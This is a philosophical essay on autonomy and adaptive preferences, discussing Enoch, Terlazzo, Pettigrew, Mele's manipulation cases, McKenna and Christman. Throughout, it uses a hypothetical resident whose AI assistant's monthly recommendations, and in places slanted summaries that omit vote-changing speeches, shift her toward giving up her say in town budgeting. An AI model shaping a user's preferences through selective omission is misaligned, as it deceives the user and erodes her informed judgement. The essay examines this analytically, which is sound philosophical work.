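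Enoch thinks someone could autonomously want to go hungry for such a reason. He imagines a woman who makes the same sacrifice where it is uncommon and no norm calls for it. She does it out of love and fully identifies with that love. Her choice may not be ideal, but he sees no failure of autonomy in it. He thinks that for any preference, one could describe a background that would make it autonomous.

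That leaves the causes of the preference, and every preference has causes outside the person. A theorist could list the bad ones, such as coercion and manipulation, but Enoch doubts that anyone can define these without moral terms, since whether a proposal is coercive seems to depend partly on what its recipient was already entitled to. He also asks why the list should include those causes and not others.

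Enoch answers that a preference falls short of full autonomy if injustice towards the person, measured against what they were entitled to, shaped it in the appropriate way. The self-starving woman's preference falls short because a social order that routinely violates her rights helped to form it. The fox's preference in the original fable does not, because nobody wronged the fox. Enoch then changes the fable so that the fox is entitled to the grapes and could reach them, but Aesop takes them away for the sake of his story, and the fox comes to prefer not having them. This preference is not autonomous, even though the fox's psychology may be exactly the same as before. The same is true of the young musician's preference if she turned to philosophy because someone lied to her about her talent. If she then lets a friend take her instruments, her consent may not have its full force, even though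 the friend didn't lie to her.

Enoch supports the proposal with the intuition that people value living by their own commitments because it makes them, to some extent, authors of their lives. Someone who acts on a preference that her oppressors gave her seems more like a pawn in somebody else's game. He doesn't claim that autonomy consists in freedom from injustice, or that such freedom is enough for autonomy. A preference may also fall short of autonomy because the person rejects it at a higher level, or because it rests on a false belief.

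### What "the appropriate way" involves

Enoch sets two requirements for an injustice to shape a preference in the appropriate way. The injustice must be done to the person who holds the preference, and the shaping must be sensitive to the injustice of the circumstances. This is why the kidnapped person's love of the piano still counts as autonomous. The kidnapping was a grave wrong, but its wrongness did not shape the preference, since a long stay in the same room for some innocent reason would presumably have had the same effect. Enoch admits that he has no complete account of which causal routes count, and relies on people recognising the deviant ones when they see them.

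Ana could have both kinds of preference. Suppose the council had no right to abolish public comment, and she joined a choir to fill her free evenings and came to love singing. Her love of singing is like the love of the piano. Her lack of desire to speak at meetings looks more like the robbed fox's distaste for grapes, because she no longer wants what the council wrongly took from her.

Enoch treats autonomy as a matter of degree. A preference is less autonomous the more serious the injustice that helped form it, and the larger the part that injustice played compared with other causes. If an innocent cause would have been enough to produce the preference without the injustice, the preference may still be autonomous. An injustice counts even if something more important outweighed it. So a council that closed the meetings in a real emergency could have acted rightly overall and still left Ana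 with a preference that isn't fully hers, provided that closing them wronged her.

People can also make such a preference their own later. Enoch suggests that they might have to understand how injustice shaped the preference and then endorse it, from motives that injustice didn't shape in the same way. Ana would have to learn that she used to want a say, that the council wrongly took it away, and that her preference then changed. She would then have to decide, for reasons that don't come from the closure, that she is happier without a say. Enoch concedes that he hasn't worked out the details, but he requires more than Frankfurt, who allowed people to endorse a desire without serious thought.

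The criterion needs a theory of justice, but Enoch thinks this is less of a drawback than it seems. In many cases the injustice is clear without a full theory. If a demanding theory implied that very many preferences are less than fully autonomous, he would take that as a sad fact about politics rather than an objection to his criterion. In Ana's case, however, the dispute is over whether the council wronged her. It probably did if it broke its own charter, but it may not have if it had won an election on a promise to automate the budget. Enoch's criterion can't itself settle whether residents suffer an injustice when AI systems take over part of their say.

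### Terlazzo and the value of the alternatives

Enoch credits Rosa Terlazzo with an earlier, similar theory, which she calls indirectly substantive. It requires that a person had genuinely valuable options and that the preference survived reflection in light of them, but it does not restrict what a person may prefer. Terlazzo wanted a theory that could criticise unjust circumstances without disrespecting the people in them. Terlazzo can say that a woman's circumstances have left her insufficiently autonomous without saying that no woman could live that way autonomously.

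The two theories disagree when options are poor and nobody is to blame. Enoch describes a man whom poverty and hardship have taught to settle for very little. If the hardship was no injustice, and the man has no higher-order objection to his modest wants, Enoch finds no deficit in them. Terlazzo could find one, because the man never had anything better to consider. The theories can also disagree when someone is to blame but good options remain. If Aesop steals the fox's grapes but leaves him in an orchard full of ripe figs, the theft still matters to Enoch, but Terlazzo might find no deficit because the fox has the figs.

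On Terlazzo's theory, whether Ana's preference is autonomous depends partly on what else she could do. If the council abolished public comment but residents can still vote, write to councillors and force a referendum, and she has thought about these options, her preference for leaving the budget alone may be autonomous even if the closure was unjust. If the automated system was the only arrangement on offer, she has had no serious alternative to compare it with. She also has to be able to recognise the alternatives. If her assistant never mentioned the referendum, she may have had fewer options to reflect on than the town gave her.

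A critic might say that Terlazzo still imposes her own values, since somebody has to judge which options are valuable. Requiring only that Ana had alternatives she herself took seriously might avoid this objection, but a person's sense of what deserves consideration can shrink along with her options, which is how the problem of adaptive preferences arose.

### The activist and the well-raised women

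Pettigrew accepts much of Enoch's reasoning. He agrees that the content of a preference isn't what makes it troubling. His example is Virginia Woolf's Angel in the House, a woman so unselfish that she takes the leg of the chicken and sits in the draught. If a man in a fairly equal society had formed the same preferences through reflection and a balanced upbringing, people might find him strange but almost admirable. But Pettigrew denies that a preference shaped by oppression always falls short of autonomy.

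Pettigrew's main counterexample is a gay man in a severely homophobic society who values self-sufficiency and has always preferred to solve his problems alone. He faces attacks in the street, police intimidation and insecure work. When he realizes he can't overcome these things by himself, he grudgingly joins a group of activists. At first their commitment to collective action irritates him, and he reminds himself that working with them is his only route to a better life. Over time he comes to value the shared work, and it becomes a large part of what gives his life meaning. Even if he could now defeat homophobia on his own, he would rather do it with his allies. This preference is adaptive because he formed it when he couldn't succeed alone, and oppression directly shaped it. Yet Pettigrew hesitates to call the choices the man bases on it nonautonomous.

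Pettigrew's second case is a society that believes men are innately wise, so it lets boys grow up without criticism, punishment or limits. It gives girls plenty of freedom but corrects them when they are selfish, cruel or violent, much as many people think good parents should. The men grow up with rotten values and the women with sound ones. The society treats women unjustly by regarding them as less autonomous and as lacking the moral sense it credits to men. The women have adapted to value the restrictions it placed on them as children, but Pettigrew is reluctant to say that they lack any autonomy.

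Enoch could answer the second case fairly well. Correcting a cruel child isn't an injustice to the child, and girls in a just society would be corrected too. The insulting belief explains why these girls were corrected, but its wrongness seems as incidental to their values as the wrongness of the kidnapping was in the piano case.

The activist is a harder case for Enoch. He could say that the injustice is incidental here too, because the man would have come to love collective work just as much if he had joined his neighbours to fight a flood. But by that reasoning the injustice would also be incidental for the self-starving woman, since a famine might have taught her to put her family first, and Enoch would not want to give up his verdict on her. He would probably do better to say that the activist has made the preference his own. The man resented what drove him to the group at the time,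 and he values the work knowing what that was. This reply, however, makes the verdict depend in large part on the man's later endorsement, when it was supposed to depend on the preference's causal history.

The same difficulty would arise in Ana's town. Suppose another resident, who always preferred to complain to the council alone, responds to the closure by joining a campaign to reopen the meetings, and comes to love campaigning. The closure shaped both preferences, but most people would more readily call the campaigner's preference her own. If their reason is that she resists the loss and Ana accepts it, they are judging the preferences by what they are for, which Enoch wanted to avoid. If they think instead that the campaigner can see what the closure did to her and Ana can't, they are closer to Colburn than to Enoch.

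### A system that creates the preferences it satisfies

Pettigrew's other objection is that Enoch's account threatens to be circular. Enoch had guarded against one kind of circle by ruling that the injustice can't consist in the damage to autonomy that it is supposed to explain. Pettigrew is concerned with a different circle, which involves the satisfaction of preferences. He suggests that what makes a social system unjust is partly that the people who live under it don't get what they want, or get it only because their wants have adapted in the bad way. But for Enoch, whether their wants have adapted in the bad way depends on whether the system is unjust.

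Pettigrew imagines a society in which the roles open to women involve caring for others, while those open to men reward pursuing their own interests. Women become somewhat more altruistic and men somewhat more self-centred, but neither to an extreme, so there is nothing bad or irrational about what either group wants. Everyone's role suits them perfectly because the roles produced their preferences. People would hesitate to call the society oppressive if these preferences are sound, but the preferences are not sound if the society is oppressive. Pettigrew thinks there may be no fact about whether the society is oppressive, rather than a fact that is hard to discover, because some of the facts that would determine the answer also depend on it.

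Enoch could reject the partial answer. Starving people, robbing them or locking them up violates their rights even if they come to like it, and reserving roles by sex may be unjust even when everyone is happy with the result. The circle is a problem only where the justice of an arrangement depends on whether people accept it. The justice of arrangements that reduce people's say over public decisions plausibly does depend on this. A council might wrong residents by automating the town's budget against their wishes, but it would not obviously wrong them if they had freely voted for the same system.

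If someone loses a say before she stops wanting it, the order of events may remove the circularity. Ana still wanted to speak when the council abolished public comment, so one can ask whether the council wronged her then without considering what she later came to want. The original story has no such moment, because the meetings stayed open. Her willingness to leave the budget to the system grew along with the assistant's recommendations, much as a recommender system can satisfy preferences that it has changed. If the arrangement's fairness depends partly on her acceptance, and the arrangement helped to produce that acceptance, Enoch's criterion may not determine whether her preference is autonomous.

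## Beth's overnight change of values and the ban on bypassing

The philosopher Alfred Mele invented Ann and Beth in his book *Autonomous Agents* (1995) to argue against theories like Frankfurt's. McKenna (2012), in *Moral Responsibility, Manipulation Arguments, and History*, quotes Mele's later version of the story. Ann and Beth are equally talented philosophers at the same university. Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost all of it. Beth values many things more than philosophy, for reasons she has thought through over many years, and believes that long days in the office would spoil a rich and varied life. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann. When persuasion fails, he secretly hires psychologists to find out what makes Ann so productive, and brainwashers to copy Ann's ranking of values into Beth overnight and erase whatever competes with it.

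The change surprises Beth, who wonders why her work is suddenly so absorbing and her social life so dull. She guesses that she had grown bored with her old life without noticing. When she examines her new values, she finds that they fully support a life of philosophy, and she embraces that life wholeheartedly. If asked why she no longer goes to budget meetings, Ana might say just as sincerely that she had grown tired of them.

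### Why Mele thinks the past matters

Beth now meets the conditions that structural theories set. Matheson (2018) explains in *The Threat from Manipulation Arguments* that the desires that move her are the ones she wants to be moved by, as Frankfurt requires. She would also defend her new life in a cool moment, as Watson requires. The same is true of Ann, so a structural theory must reach the same verdict on both women.

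Mele thinks Ann and Beth should get different verdicts. Ann made herself the philosopher she is. Beth had also made herself who she was, but the brainwashers removed the values she had developed and gave her no opportunity to resist. Mele concludes that Beth isn't autonomous in this part of her life, and that she must differ from Ann in how she came to have her values.

The verdict holds even when the new values are good. In Mele's case of Art and Bart, Art has spent years making himself so generous that he could not refuse a homeless child's reasonable request for help. Bart was a selfish man who enjoyed humiliating homeless people until last night, when someone replaced his values with Art's. This morning each helps a child. Bart's new values are much better than his old ones, but he seems to have no more claim to them than Beth has to hers.

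### Bypassing

Bypassing means changing a person's values without engaging their capacity to assess, accept or reject them. Weimer lists the capacities Mele has in mind, which include revising one's values rationally and coming to identify with them through informed, critical reflection. The dean engaged these capacities when he tried to persuade Beth, and she used them to turn him down, but the brainwashers changed her values without engaging them.

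On Mele's 1995 account, people do not possess a value autonomously if they are compelled to have it. They are compelled if they acquired the value through bypassing that left them practically unable to shed it. A person is practically unable to shed a value if nothing they could voluntarily do would put them in a position to lose it, and no outside event is likely to do so either. Mele makes an exception for people who arranged the bypassing themselves. If Beth had hired the brainwashers because she wanted to love her work more, her new values might be her own.

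Neither half of this test would be plausible alone. McKenna points out that most people have values they can't drop at will. He can't decide to care less about his wife's welfare, and nobody would conclude that his concern for her isn't his own. Bypassing is also common and often trivial. Mele imagines Carl, who has resolved not to snack for six months but has a few resistible urges every day and sometimes gives in. Suppose a manipulator causes one such urge a day by flashing subliminal messages at him, and Carl yields about one time in twenty. It would be odd to excuse him for the snacks caused by those messages but not for the others.

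### The four clauses

Mele's later work is about moral responsibility for actions. He is interested in direct responsibility, which a person doesn't have solely because they are responsible for something else. A drunk driver who can no longer control the car may be responsible for a crash only because he is responsible for having got drunk, so his responsibility for the crash is indirect. In 2025 Mele restated a condition from his book *Manipulated Agents* (2019). A person does not act freely, and is not morally responsible for the action, if all of the following are true:

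1. For years, until manipulators intervened, the person's values ruled out even a desire to do such a thing.
2. The person was morally responsible for having those long-standing values.
3. Very recent manipulation suddenly and radically changed the person's values, so that the action became attractive. The person did not consent to the manipulation and is not responsible for it.
4. Because of the change, the person either can't bring themselves to act differently, or could do so only by drawing on implanted values that are radically unlike the old ones.

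The inability in the last clause is an unusual kind, like the one Martin Luther is supposed to have expressed when he said he could do no other than make his protest. Daniel Dennett, whose reading Mele borrows, takes Luther to have had full self-control and to have seen his situation too clearly to act in any other way.

Mele's case of Sweet Sally fits all four clauses. Sally is one of the gentlest people alive, and her character rules out any desire to seriously harm anyone. While she sleeps, psychologists erase her values and give her those of Chuck, a man who enjoys killing and who deliberately rid himself of his reservations about cruelty when he was younger. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour George. The desire surprises her, but she checks it against the rest of her values, finds that it fits, and kills him that afternoon. Any ability she had to hold back would have come from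 something else the psychologists gave her, such as Chuck's caution about getting caught.

The clauses apply less clearly to Beth, because her old values put philosophy below other things but may not have ruled out every wish to spend a Sunday on it. They would apply more clearly if she skipped a beloved sister's wedding to finish an article, assuming that the old Beth could never have wanted to do that.

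The condition describes only one way of not being responsible, so a person who falls outside it may still not be responsible. Mele would excuse a small child if manipulators had replaced the child's values, even though a small child has no long-standing values and so falls outside the condition. He could keep the condition narrow because he needed only one convincing kind of case to show that Frankfurt was wrong to call a person's past irrelevant.

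### From responsibility to autonomy

Whether a person is responsible for an action is a separate question from whether the value behind it is their own. De Marco (2022) notes in *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing* that, on Mele's view, someone can be directly responsible for acting on an attitude they are compelled to have, for example if they can still act differently because of older values that survived the manipulation. If Ana had promised a neighbour that she would speak at a meeting but stayed at home, the neighbour could reasonably blame her, even if the assistant had bypassed her judgement in giving her the preference for staying at home.

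The stories about Beth and Sally may be better evidence about autonomy than about responsibility. De Marco and Cyr, in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, report John Martin Fischer's suggestion that people who excuse the victims of such manipulation are really noticing a loss of autonomy, and that responsibility doesn't require autonomy. Nomy Arpaly, whom McKenna cites in Frankfurt's defence, accepts that the dean violated Beth's autonomy in one sense. But this could mean just that he wronged her by deciding for her what kind of person she would be. Frankfurt could agree and still hold that the values are now hers. Mele makes the stronger claim that Beth lacks autonomy afterwards as well.

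The 1995 account is therefore more useful for the authenticity condition. It concerns possessing a value, and it doesn't require that the change was recent or sudden, or that the person was responsible for their earlier values. The four clauses add a clear example of a past that disqualifies someone, and Mele's reasons for stopping there also apply to autonomy.

### Athena and the minutelings

Both of Mele's accounts set a negative historical condition, which requires only that a person's past not include something of a certain kind. A positive historical condition requires that the past did include something, such as the person's having taken part in forming their own values. What David Zimmerman calls instant agents, imaginary beings who come into existence fully formed, meet the negative condition but not the positive one, because they have no past.

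Mele's Athena appears by magic with a complete set of beliefs, desires and values, and with the power to shed any of them. She has never done anything, so she fails every positive condition. Yet Mele sees no obstacle to her possessing her values autonomously, since nobody overrode her judgement to install them and she can shed them. He isn't sure Athena is possible. On Donald Davidson's view of the mind, a being with no past would have no thoughts.

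Mele's minutelings avoid that difficulty. Scientists grow cloned human bodies, keep them unconscious for years while exercising their muscles, and then give each one a copy of a real person's psychology, including apparent memories. Each minuteling wakes up, lives for at most a minute, and faces a morally important decision. Every positive condition of this sort implies that nobody could be responsible for their first action. Mele doesn't know whether a minuteling is responsible for what it decides, but he thinks that if it might be, it is safer not to make that claim.

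Fischer and Mark Ravizza defend a positive condition. They think people become responsible by coming to see themselves as agents whose choices have effects and as fair targets of attitudes such as gratitude and resentment, provided they base this view on appropriate evidence. Mele replies with the case of Phil, a kind man who believes on philosophical grounds that nobody deserves praise or blame. Overnight, surgeons implant the belief that he himself does. The next morning he helps to build a house for charity, as he often does at weekends. Phil's new view of himself isn't based on appropriate evidence, but few people would say that he deserves no credit for helping.

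### McKenna's defence of Frankfurt

McKenna uses an instant agent to argue that Frankfurt may have been right. A god creates Suzie Instant as a healthy thirty-year-old with a lifetime of false memories, including one of her father buying her a pony. She can't shed some of her values, though they don't force her to act on them. Elsewhere the same god creates Suzie Normal as a fertilised egg and leaves her to grow up. At thirty she matches Suzie Instant exactly, faces the same choice and makes it in the same way. McKenna finds it arbitrary to call only Suzie Normal free just because her history took thirty years and Suzie Instant's took a moment. But if Suzie Instant's state of mind is enough to make her free, Beth's should be enough to make Beth free too.

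McKenna then offers two explanations for why people resist this conclusion about Beth. Unlike Beth, Ann is responsible for her character as well as her actions, and people may mistake this for a difference in how freely the two women act. They may also be responding to the terrible wrong the dean did to Beth, which may be a reason to go easy on her even if she deserves blame. Finally, he asks readers to imagine dealing with Beth in person. If she insulted someone's child, she would understand what she had done as well as Ann would, and resentment wouldn't seem out of place.

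These points are fairly persuasive about blame, but they do less to show that Beth's values are her own. Someone could resent the insult and still think the brainwashers determined what Beth now cares about. Other defenders of Frankfurt's position point to real people, such as religious converts and new parents, whose values sometimes change radically in ways they neither foresaw nor controlled. Most people would say a new father's devotion to his daughter is his own. Mele could reply that the father spends every day with his daughter and can judge whether she is worth the effort, whereas Beth became enthusiastic about philosophy before she had any new experience of it.

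Mele's negative condition also lets him accept that Suzie Instant is free while denying that Beth is. The dean's brainwashers bypassed capacities that Beth already had, whereas Suzie had none for the god to bypass.

McKenna doubts that a negative condition is enough on its own. He imagines another version of Ann, Ann*, who absorbed her love of philosophy from two obsessive professors and never questioned it. Nobody brainwashed her, so she meets the negative condition. But if brainwashers replaced her values, they wouldn't be destroying anything she had worked for. McKenna thinks the best explanation is that she would lose the opportunity to shape her values for herself, which she had always had but never used. Having had this opportunity is a positive condition, which both Beth and Suzie Instant fail.

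He finds this proposal very appealing but sees a drawback. Many people may never have had much opportunity to assess their values, and others tried to do so knowing very little about the alternatives. He stays neutral in the 2012 paper but later developed his own historical theory in *A Modest Historical Theory of Moral Responsibility* (2016).

Ana would probably satisfy a requirement of opportunity, because she could have gone to a meeting or read the budget at any time in those three years. It wouldn't matter that she never did. A housebound resident whose only source of information was the assistant would be in a weaker position, even if she now had the same preference as Ana for the same reasons.

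### The storm and the goddess

Manipulator-focused views offer an alternative to the bypassing explanation of what went wrong with Beth, namely that she became subject to another person's will. De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, compare the two kinds of view using cases on which they differ. In one, Natalie is as gentle as Sally until an electromagnetic storm over her house changes her values in the same way while she sleeps, and she too kills her neighbour. Many people who excuse Sally will also excuse Natalie, although no one manipulated her, and a bypassing view can explain why. Mele cites a similar real case, in which a brain tumour made a man a paedophile and his paedophilia disappeared after surgeons removed the tumour.

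Manipulator-focused views better explain the case of Ernie, another of Mele's thought experiments. The goddess Diana can predict everything that will happen in her universe. She designs a fertilised egg so that it will grow into Ernie, who will perform a certain action thirty years later. Ernie grows up normally and makes up his own mind. Diana did not bypass his capacities, because he had none when she designed the egg, yet many people think he is less than fully responsible for the action she planned.

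Philosophers have struggled to say exactly which feature of the manipulator matters. Robyn Repko Waller argues that people deserve less praise or blame for an action if someone else intended it and intervened to bring it about. But this also applies when someone eats a chocolate bar because a friend suggested it. De Marco and Cyr add cases in which the manipulation has an unintended result. Suppose Sally's manipulators had meant her to kill George, but she killed another neighbour, Henry. They didn't intend Henry's death, but Sally seems no more responsible for it than she would have been for George's.

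Gideon Yaffe's version resembles slow influence more closely. In his example, someone raises a prisoner in a dark room to be docile and never threaten the monarch. If the prisoner began to develop differently, the captor would step in. Misfortune could confine and condition another person in the same way, but nothing would then correct that person, so the prisoner has fewer possible lives open to him. Yaffe allows that a robotic tutor could correct someone in this way without having any intention. Ana's situation would be somewhat like the prisoner's if her assistant changed its arguments every time her interest in the meetings revived, and would have gone on doing so until her interest faded. If the assistant gave the same advice every month whatever she did, she could have drifted away from that advice at any time.

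De Marco and Cyr conclude that every view so far has some counterintuitive results. They say that several kinds of case besides Natalie's count against manipulator-focused views and not against bypassing views, though they don't say that manipulator-focused views have more counterintuitive results. Matheson makes the more basic complaint that the ban on bypassing is ad hoc, because philosophers added it only to get the verdicts they wanted. That may be a fair criticism of its use in debates about free will, but it is less convincing about autonomy. Assessing one's own values is a large part of governing oneself, so a theory of self-government has an obvious reason to exclude a process that cuts a person out of that assessment.

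### Three years of summaries

Mele's four clauses do not cover Ana. She used to speak at budget meetings, but her values probably never ruled out wanting to leave the budget to somebody else. Her preference also changed over three years, not overnight. The preference may still not be her own, since the clauses describe only one kind of disqualifying past.

De Marco comes closer to her case by weakening the influence. A machine sends out random radio signals that affect a man called Plum, who then kills someone. In the strong version, the signals overturn his values as suddenly as the psychologists overturned Sally's. In the weak version, a signal only prompts him to see his situation in a certain way, as a friend's provocative remark might, and he can still assess the thought and reject it. De Marco thinks he is responsible in the weak version. Weak signals throughout Plum's life wouldn't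 clearly change that, because they might be no worse than the marketing, product design and nudges that people already live with. Between the two extremes, De Marco suggests that responsibility may diminish by degrees, depending on how severe the change is and how much it impairs the person's capacities and opportunities.

De Marco stipulates that Plum's weak signals never add up to a reversal of his values. But Ana, who used to speak at every meeting, received thirty-six monthly recommendations, and even if each moved her only slightly, together they might have changed her values almost as much as Beth's changed. People often change that much in three years through ordinary conversation, and a friend who argued with Ana every month might have had the same effect, so the size of the change can't be what distinguishes the friend from the brainwashers.

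On the 1995 account, Ana's autonomy depends instead on whether the process engaged her judgement and whether she could now lose the preference. If the assistant gave reasons that she understood and could check, it engaged the same capacities as the dean did when he tried to persuade Beth. Ana's preference is then not a product of bypassing, however long the conversation lasted. If repetition made the automated system feel like the natural choice, some bypassing probably occurred, but Carl's snacks show that she would also have to be unable to shed the preference for it to undermine her autonomy.

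Slanted summaries are harder to classify. Suppose the assistant left out every speech that changed a vote, and Ana, reasoning carefully from the rest, concluded that speaking was pointless. She used her judgement fully, and in that sense the assistant bypassed nothing. But the capacities on Mele's list include informed reflection, and someone who controls the information can prevent that without interfering with her reasoning. Even if this counts as bypassing, Ana may not be compelled to keep her preference. She could go to a meeting, watch a neighbour's speech change a vote, and start to care about the budget again. Because she could do this voluntarily, she isn't stuck with her preference in Mele's sense, although nothing in the summaries would give her a reason to go.

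## The deferential wife and the test of accepting one's history

In 1973 the philosopher Thomas Hill described a woman who defers to her husband although nobody has brainwashed her. She buys the clothes he likes, invites the guests he chooses, and moves to a new city for his career, treating her own friendships as unimportant by comparison. She seldom forms interests or values of her own, and when she does, she ranks them below his. She is happy, and she is glad and proud to serve him, but she doesn't do it in order to be happy or in exchange for his giving way on other matters.

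In *Ghost-Written Lives*, Garnett stipulates that the woman philosophers call the deferential wife fears neither violence nor a ruinous divorce, and that she isn't making the best of bad options. He concedes that this is unrealistic, since many women defer because society has made their money or standing depend on it. But a woman who defers grudgingly for security has a problem with her options, and Garnett wants to consider someone who would defer even if she had better ones.

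The ideas that worked for the fox and for Beth do not help much with the deferential wife, because she need not have lost an option she once wanted, and her values may have come from the same kind of upbringing that gives everyone their basic values. Many people still doubt that she governs herself. John Christman approaches that doubt by considering how she would respond to her own past.

### The conditions of 1991

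Christman set out his theory in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991). Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes its three conditions, which come to this:

- **Resistance:** the person did not resist the desire's development when they attended to it, or would not have resisted if they had.
- **Uninhibited reflection:** this lack of resistance did not arise under the influence of anything that inhibits self-reflection.
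- **Rationality:** the person's reflection is minimally rational and free of self-deception.

The words "would not have" matter because few people watch their desires form. Christman also set a low standard of rationality. A person's beliefs must not contain obvious contradictions, but their reasons need not be objectively good. He thought a test requiring objectively good reasons would be detached from the judgements real people make, and so would no longer measure self-government.

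Christman included the condition on inhibited reflection because of a weakness he saw in a similar proposal. Robert Young had suggested in 1980 that a desire is a person's own if they still identify with it after learning how their upbringing produced it. Christman replied that conditioning could be strong enough to control that later reaction as well.

Suppose the wife's parents praised her for giving way to her brothers. If she noticed this at twelve and thought it was how good girls behaved, she did not resist. If she never noticed, the resistance condition depends on whether she would have resisted if she had, and a child who wanted her parents' approval would probably have gone along with it. She is likely to meet the condition in either case.

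It is harder to say whether anything inhibited her reflection. If her parents punished her for asking why her brothers never cleared the table, her lack of resistance shows very little. If they answered her patiently, and she had friends whose families lived differently, she seems to meet the condition. Hill's description fits both childhoods. A third is possible, in which nobody stopped her from asking questions but she grew up sure that her own objections counted for little. *Limiting Heteronomy* (Rodríguez Apólito, 2020) cites a 1991 objection of this kind by Paul Benson, that a woman might be so unsure of her worth apart from men's opinion of her that she would be content to learn that men's interests had shaped her. It is unclear whether such self-doubt inhibits her reflection or is simply one of the attitudes she reflects with.

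The rationality condition is easier for her to meet. She can believe without contradiction that wives should serve their husbands and that she should therefore serve hers, and the condition does not require the belief about wives to be true. She would fail it if she told herself that her husband would do the same for her while avoiding all evidence that he wouldn't. So if her upbringing left her free to ask questions and she does not deceive herself about her husband, her deference is autonomous on the 1991 theory.

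### Mele's objection and the piano teacher

Mele pointed out that these conditions require rationality only in a person's reflection on how the desire developed. Someone could meet that requirement and still be irrational about the desire now. Present control matters too. Mele imagines a sprinter at the starting line who hears a shout and briefly wants not to run. Because spectators have played pranks on her before, she has a policy of ignoring shouts unless she sees something in her way. Her passing reluctance doesn't make her desire to run any less autonomous. Mele thinks the case might be different if she judged it best not to run but could not control her desire to start.

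The wife could similarly have taken up her role freely at twenty and, at fifty, think it foolish but be unable to stop. Her change of mind wouldn't alter how her desire developed, so she would still pass the 1991 test, even though she would now resemble Frankfurt's unwilling addict. Christman told Mele that he wanted to require minimal rationality in the present as well, which Mele called a step in a promising direction.

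In his reply, *Defending Historical Autonomy*, Christman (1993) extended the theory from desires to values, character traits and other states of mind, but admitted that two problems remained. First, what someone would have done if they had paid attention can depend on irrelevant accidents. The wife might have resisted if she had noticed her parents' favouritism on the day of a quarrel, but not if she had noticed it on her birthday. Second, people's judgment of a trait can differ from their judgment of how they acquired it. Christman says he might love being able to play the piano but hate his crotchety old teacher's methods. Because the 1991 test concerns resistance to how a trait developed, it could imply that his love of playing isn't his own.

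### Alienation in light of one's history

Christman's revised theory appeared in his book *The Politics of Persons* (2009), and Quante (2012) quotes it in full in *Autonomous by default*. The theory applies to a person's "basic organizing values and commitments". Its competence condition requires that the person be able to form effective intentions on the basis of the value in question and have a general capacity for critical reflection.

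Christman's authenticity condition is hypothetical. A value is a person's own if they would not be alienated from it after sustained critical reflection on it, under a variety of conditions and in light of the "historical processes (adequately described)" that produced it. The reflection must be free of distortion. A person is alienated from a value if they feel and judge that it "cannot be sustained as part of an acceptable autobiographical narrative", given the practical identity they have developed over time.

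In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman describes alienation from a trait as feeling constricted by it, as if by an external force, and wanting to reject it, change it and resist its effects. Ordinary regret is not enough. His example is a woman devoted to a revolutionary cause who discovers that her devotion exists only because she was once kidnapped and tortured, a memory she had suppressed. If the discovery would make her disavow the cause, her devotion was never autonomous, even before she learned its origin. But if someone thinks their upbringing was too strict and still accepts how they turned out, their traits are their own.

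This solves the problem of the piano teacher, because the pupil can hate the lessons and still love the piano. Rodríguez Apólito recounts a grimmer version from the 2009 book, in which a woman enjoys playing the piano but does not remember that her teacher abused her as a child. Christman holds that her playing is not autonomous, because she would feel acutely alienated from it if she knew. Enoch considers the kidnapped pianist's love of the piano autonomous because the injustice of the kidnapping did not shape it, but Christman would need to know how that particular pianist would react to learning how that love developed.

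The revised theory also differs from Mele's on whether people can make their values autonomous by approving of them despite a bad past. If manipulators have given someone values that the person can't shed, Mele does not think the person's approval makes those values autonomous, even if the person knows about the manipulation. On Christman's theory it could, provided nothing distorts the person's reflection. Rodríguez Apólito prefers Christman's approach because people who grew up under oppression can come to terms with how it shaped them. But that advantage depends on being able to tell whether someone has come to terms with their past or their past has produced the approval. Christman's list of distorting factors includes drugs, torture, intimidation, and an education that severely limits the chance to raise questions, but it doesn't obviously include a happy childhood in which everyone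 agreed that wives should defer to their husbands.

Suppose the wife learns that her mother praised her only for serving others and praised her brothers for speaking their minds. Her deference is not autonomous if learning this would fill her with revulsion at it, but it probably is if she would feel grateful to her mother. Garnett concludes that her deference need not differ from anyone else's values, either in its history or in her attitude to that history. Walsh (2023), in *Substantive or Procedural Autonomy*, gives the smaller example of a woman who chooses crippling stilettos. She understands the gender norms and economic forces behind her choice, and may market the shoes for a living, but knowing this does not alienate her from her desire to wear them.

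### Quante's criticism

Christman had adopted non-alienation partly to avoid the ambiguity of "identification", but Quante argues that "alienation" is ambiguous too. It could mean that the wife merely wishes she deferred less, or that she rejects her deference so violently that she can no longer function as one person. If mild rejection is enough to remove autonomy, the test is about as demanding as wholeheartedness, a standard Christman wanted to avoid. If only violent rejection counts, as Quante thinks a charitable reader should assume, the test excludes very few people. A wife who has disliked her deference for years but copes with it would pass.

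Quante also denies that rejecting a trait is a sign of lost autonomy. He thinks that criticising one's own character is a way of governing oneself, and that autonomy suffers only if the rejection leaves the person unable to act. This is partly right, since a wife who starts to dislike her own servility seems to be governing herself more than before. But Christman can reply that his theory applies to one trait at a time, so her criticism may be fully autonomous even if the habit she criticises is not.

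The objection about hypothetical reflection is more serious. The imagined person has to judge by someone's standards. If they are the wife's own, her discomfort counts for little, so she will probably approve of her deference. If they are an onlooker's, the verdict may be wiser, but it no longer depends on her history, which defeats the purpose of examining that history.

Quante would give up the search for a complete list of conditions for autonomy. He would treat adults as autonomous by default and investigate only when someone gives a good reason for doubt in a particular case. This is closer to how people treat each other, and the wife would not have to prove that she is autonomous. But people who disagree about whether she is autonomous also disagree about whether an upbringing like hers is a good reason for doubt.

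### Choosing to serve

Dworkin and Christman both accept that a person can autonomously choose subservience. Dworkin imagines someone who wants to act at the command of others, defines himself as a slave and endorses that attitude. "My autonomy consists in being a slave," this person concludes, and Dworkin finds nothing in the idea of autonomy that rules this out. Philosophers use the term "content-neutral" for theories that allow such a choice.

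Marina Oshana, Natalie Stoljar and Benson reject this result for different reasons. On Oshana's view, as Rodríguez Apólito explains it, the wife lacks autonomy because she is subservient, whether or not she wants to be. *Reconsidering Relational Autonomy* (Baumann, 2008) distinguishes theories on which social conditions help cause autonomy from theories on which they are part of it. Christman can agree that life under a domineering husband may cause a woman to lose the habit of reflection, but Oshana holds that being under his authority is itself a loss of autonomy, however well she reflects.

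Stoljar objects that a wife who has absorbed a false norm about what women are for may be unable to recognise it as false, and then reflects using the norm she ought to question. Stoljar has more recently argued that demeaning stereotypes can restrict even women who see through them. Benson thinks oppression can damage a woman's sense of her own worth, and that autonomy requires her to trust her own judgement and regard herself as fit to answer for what she does.

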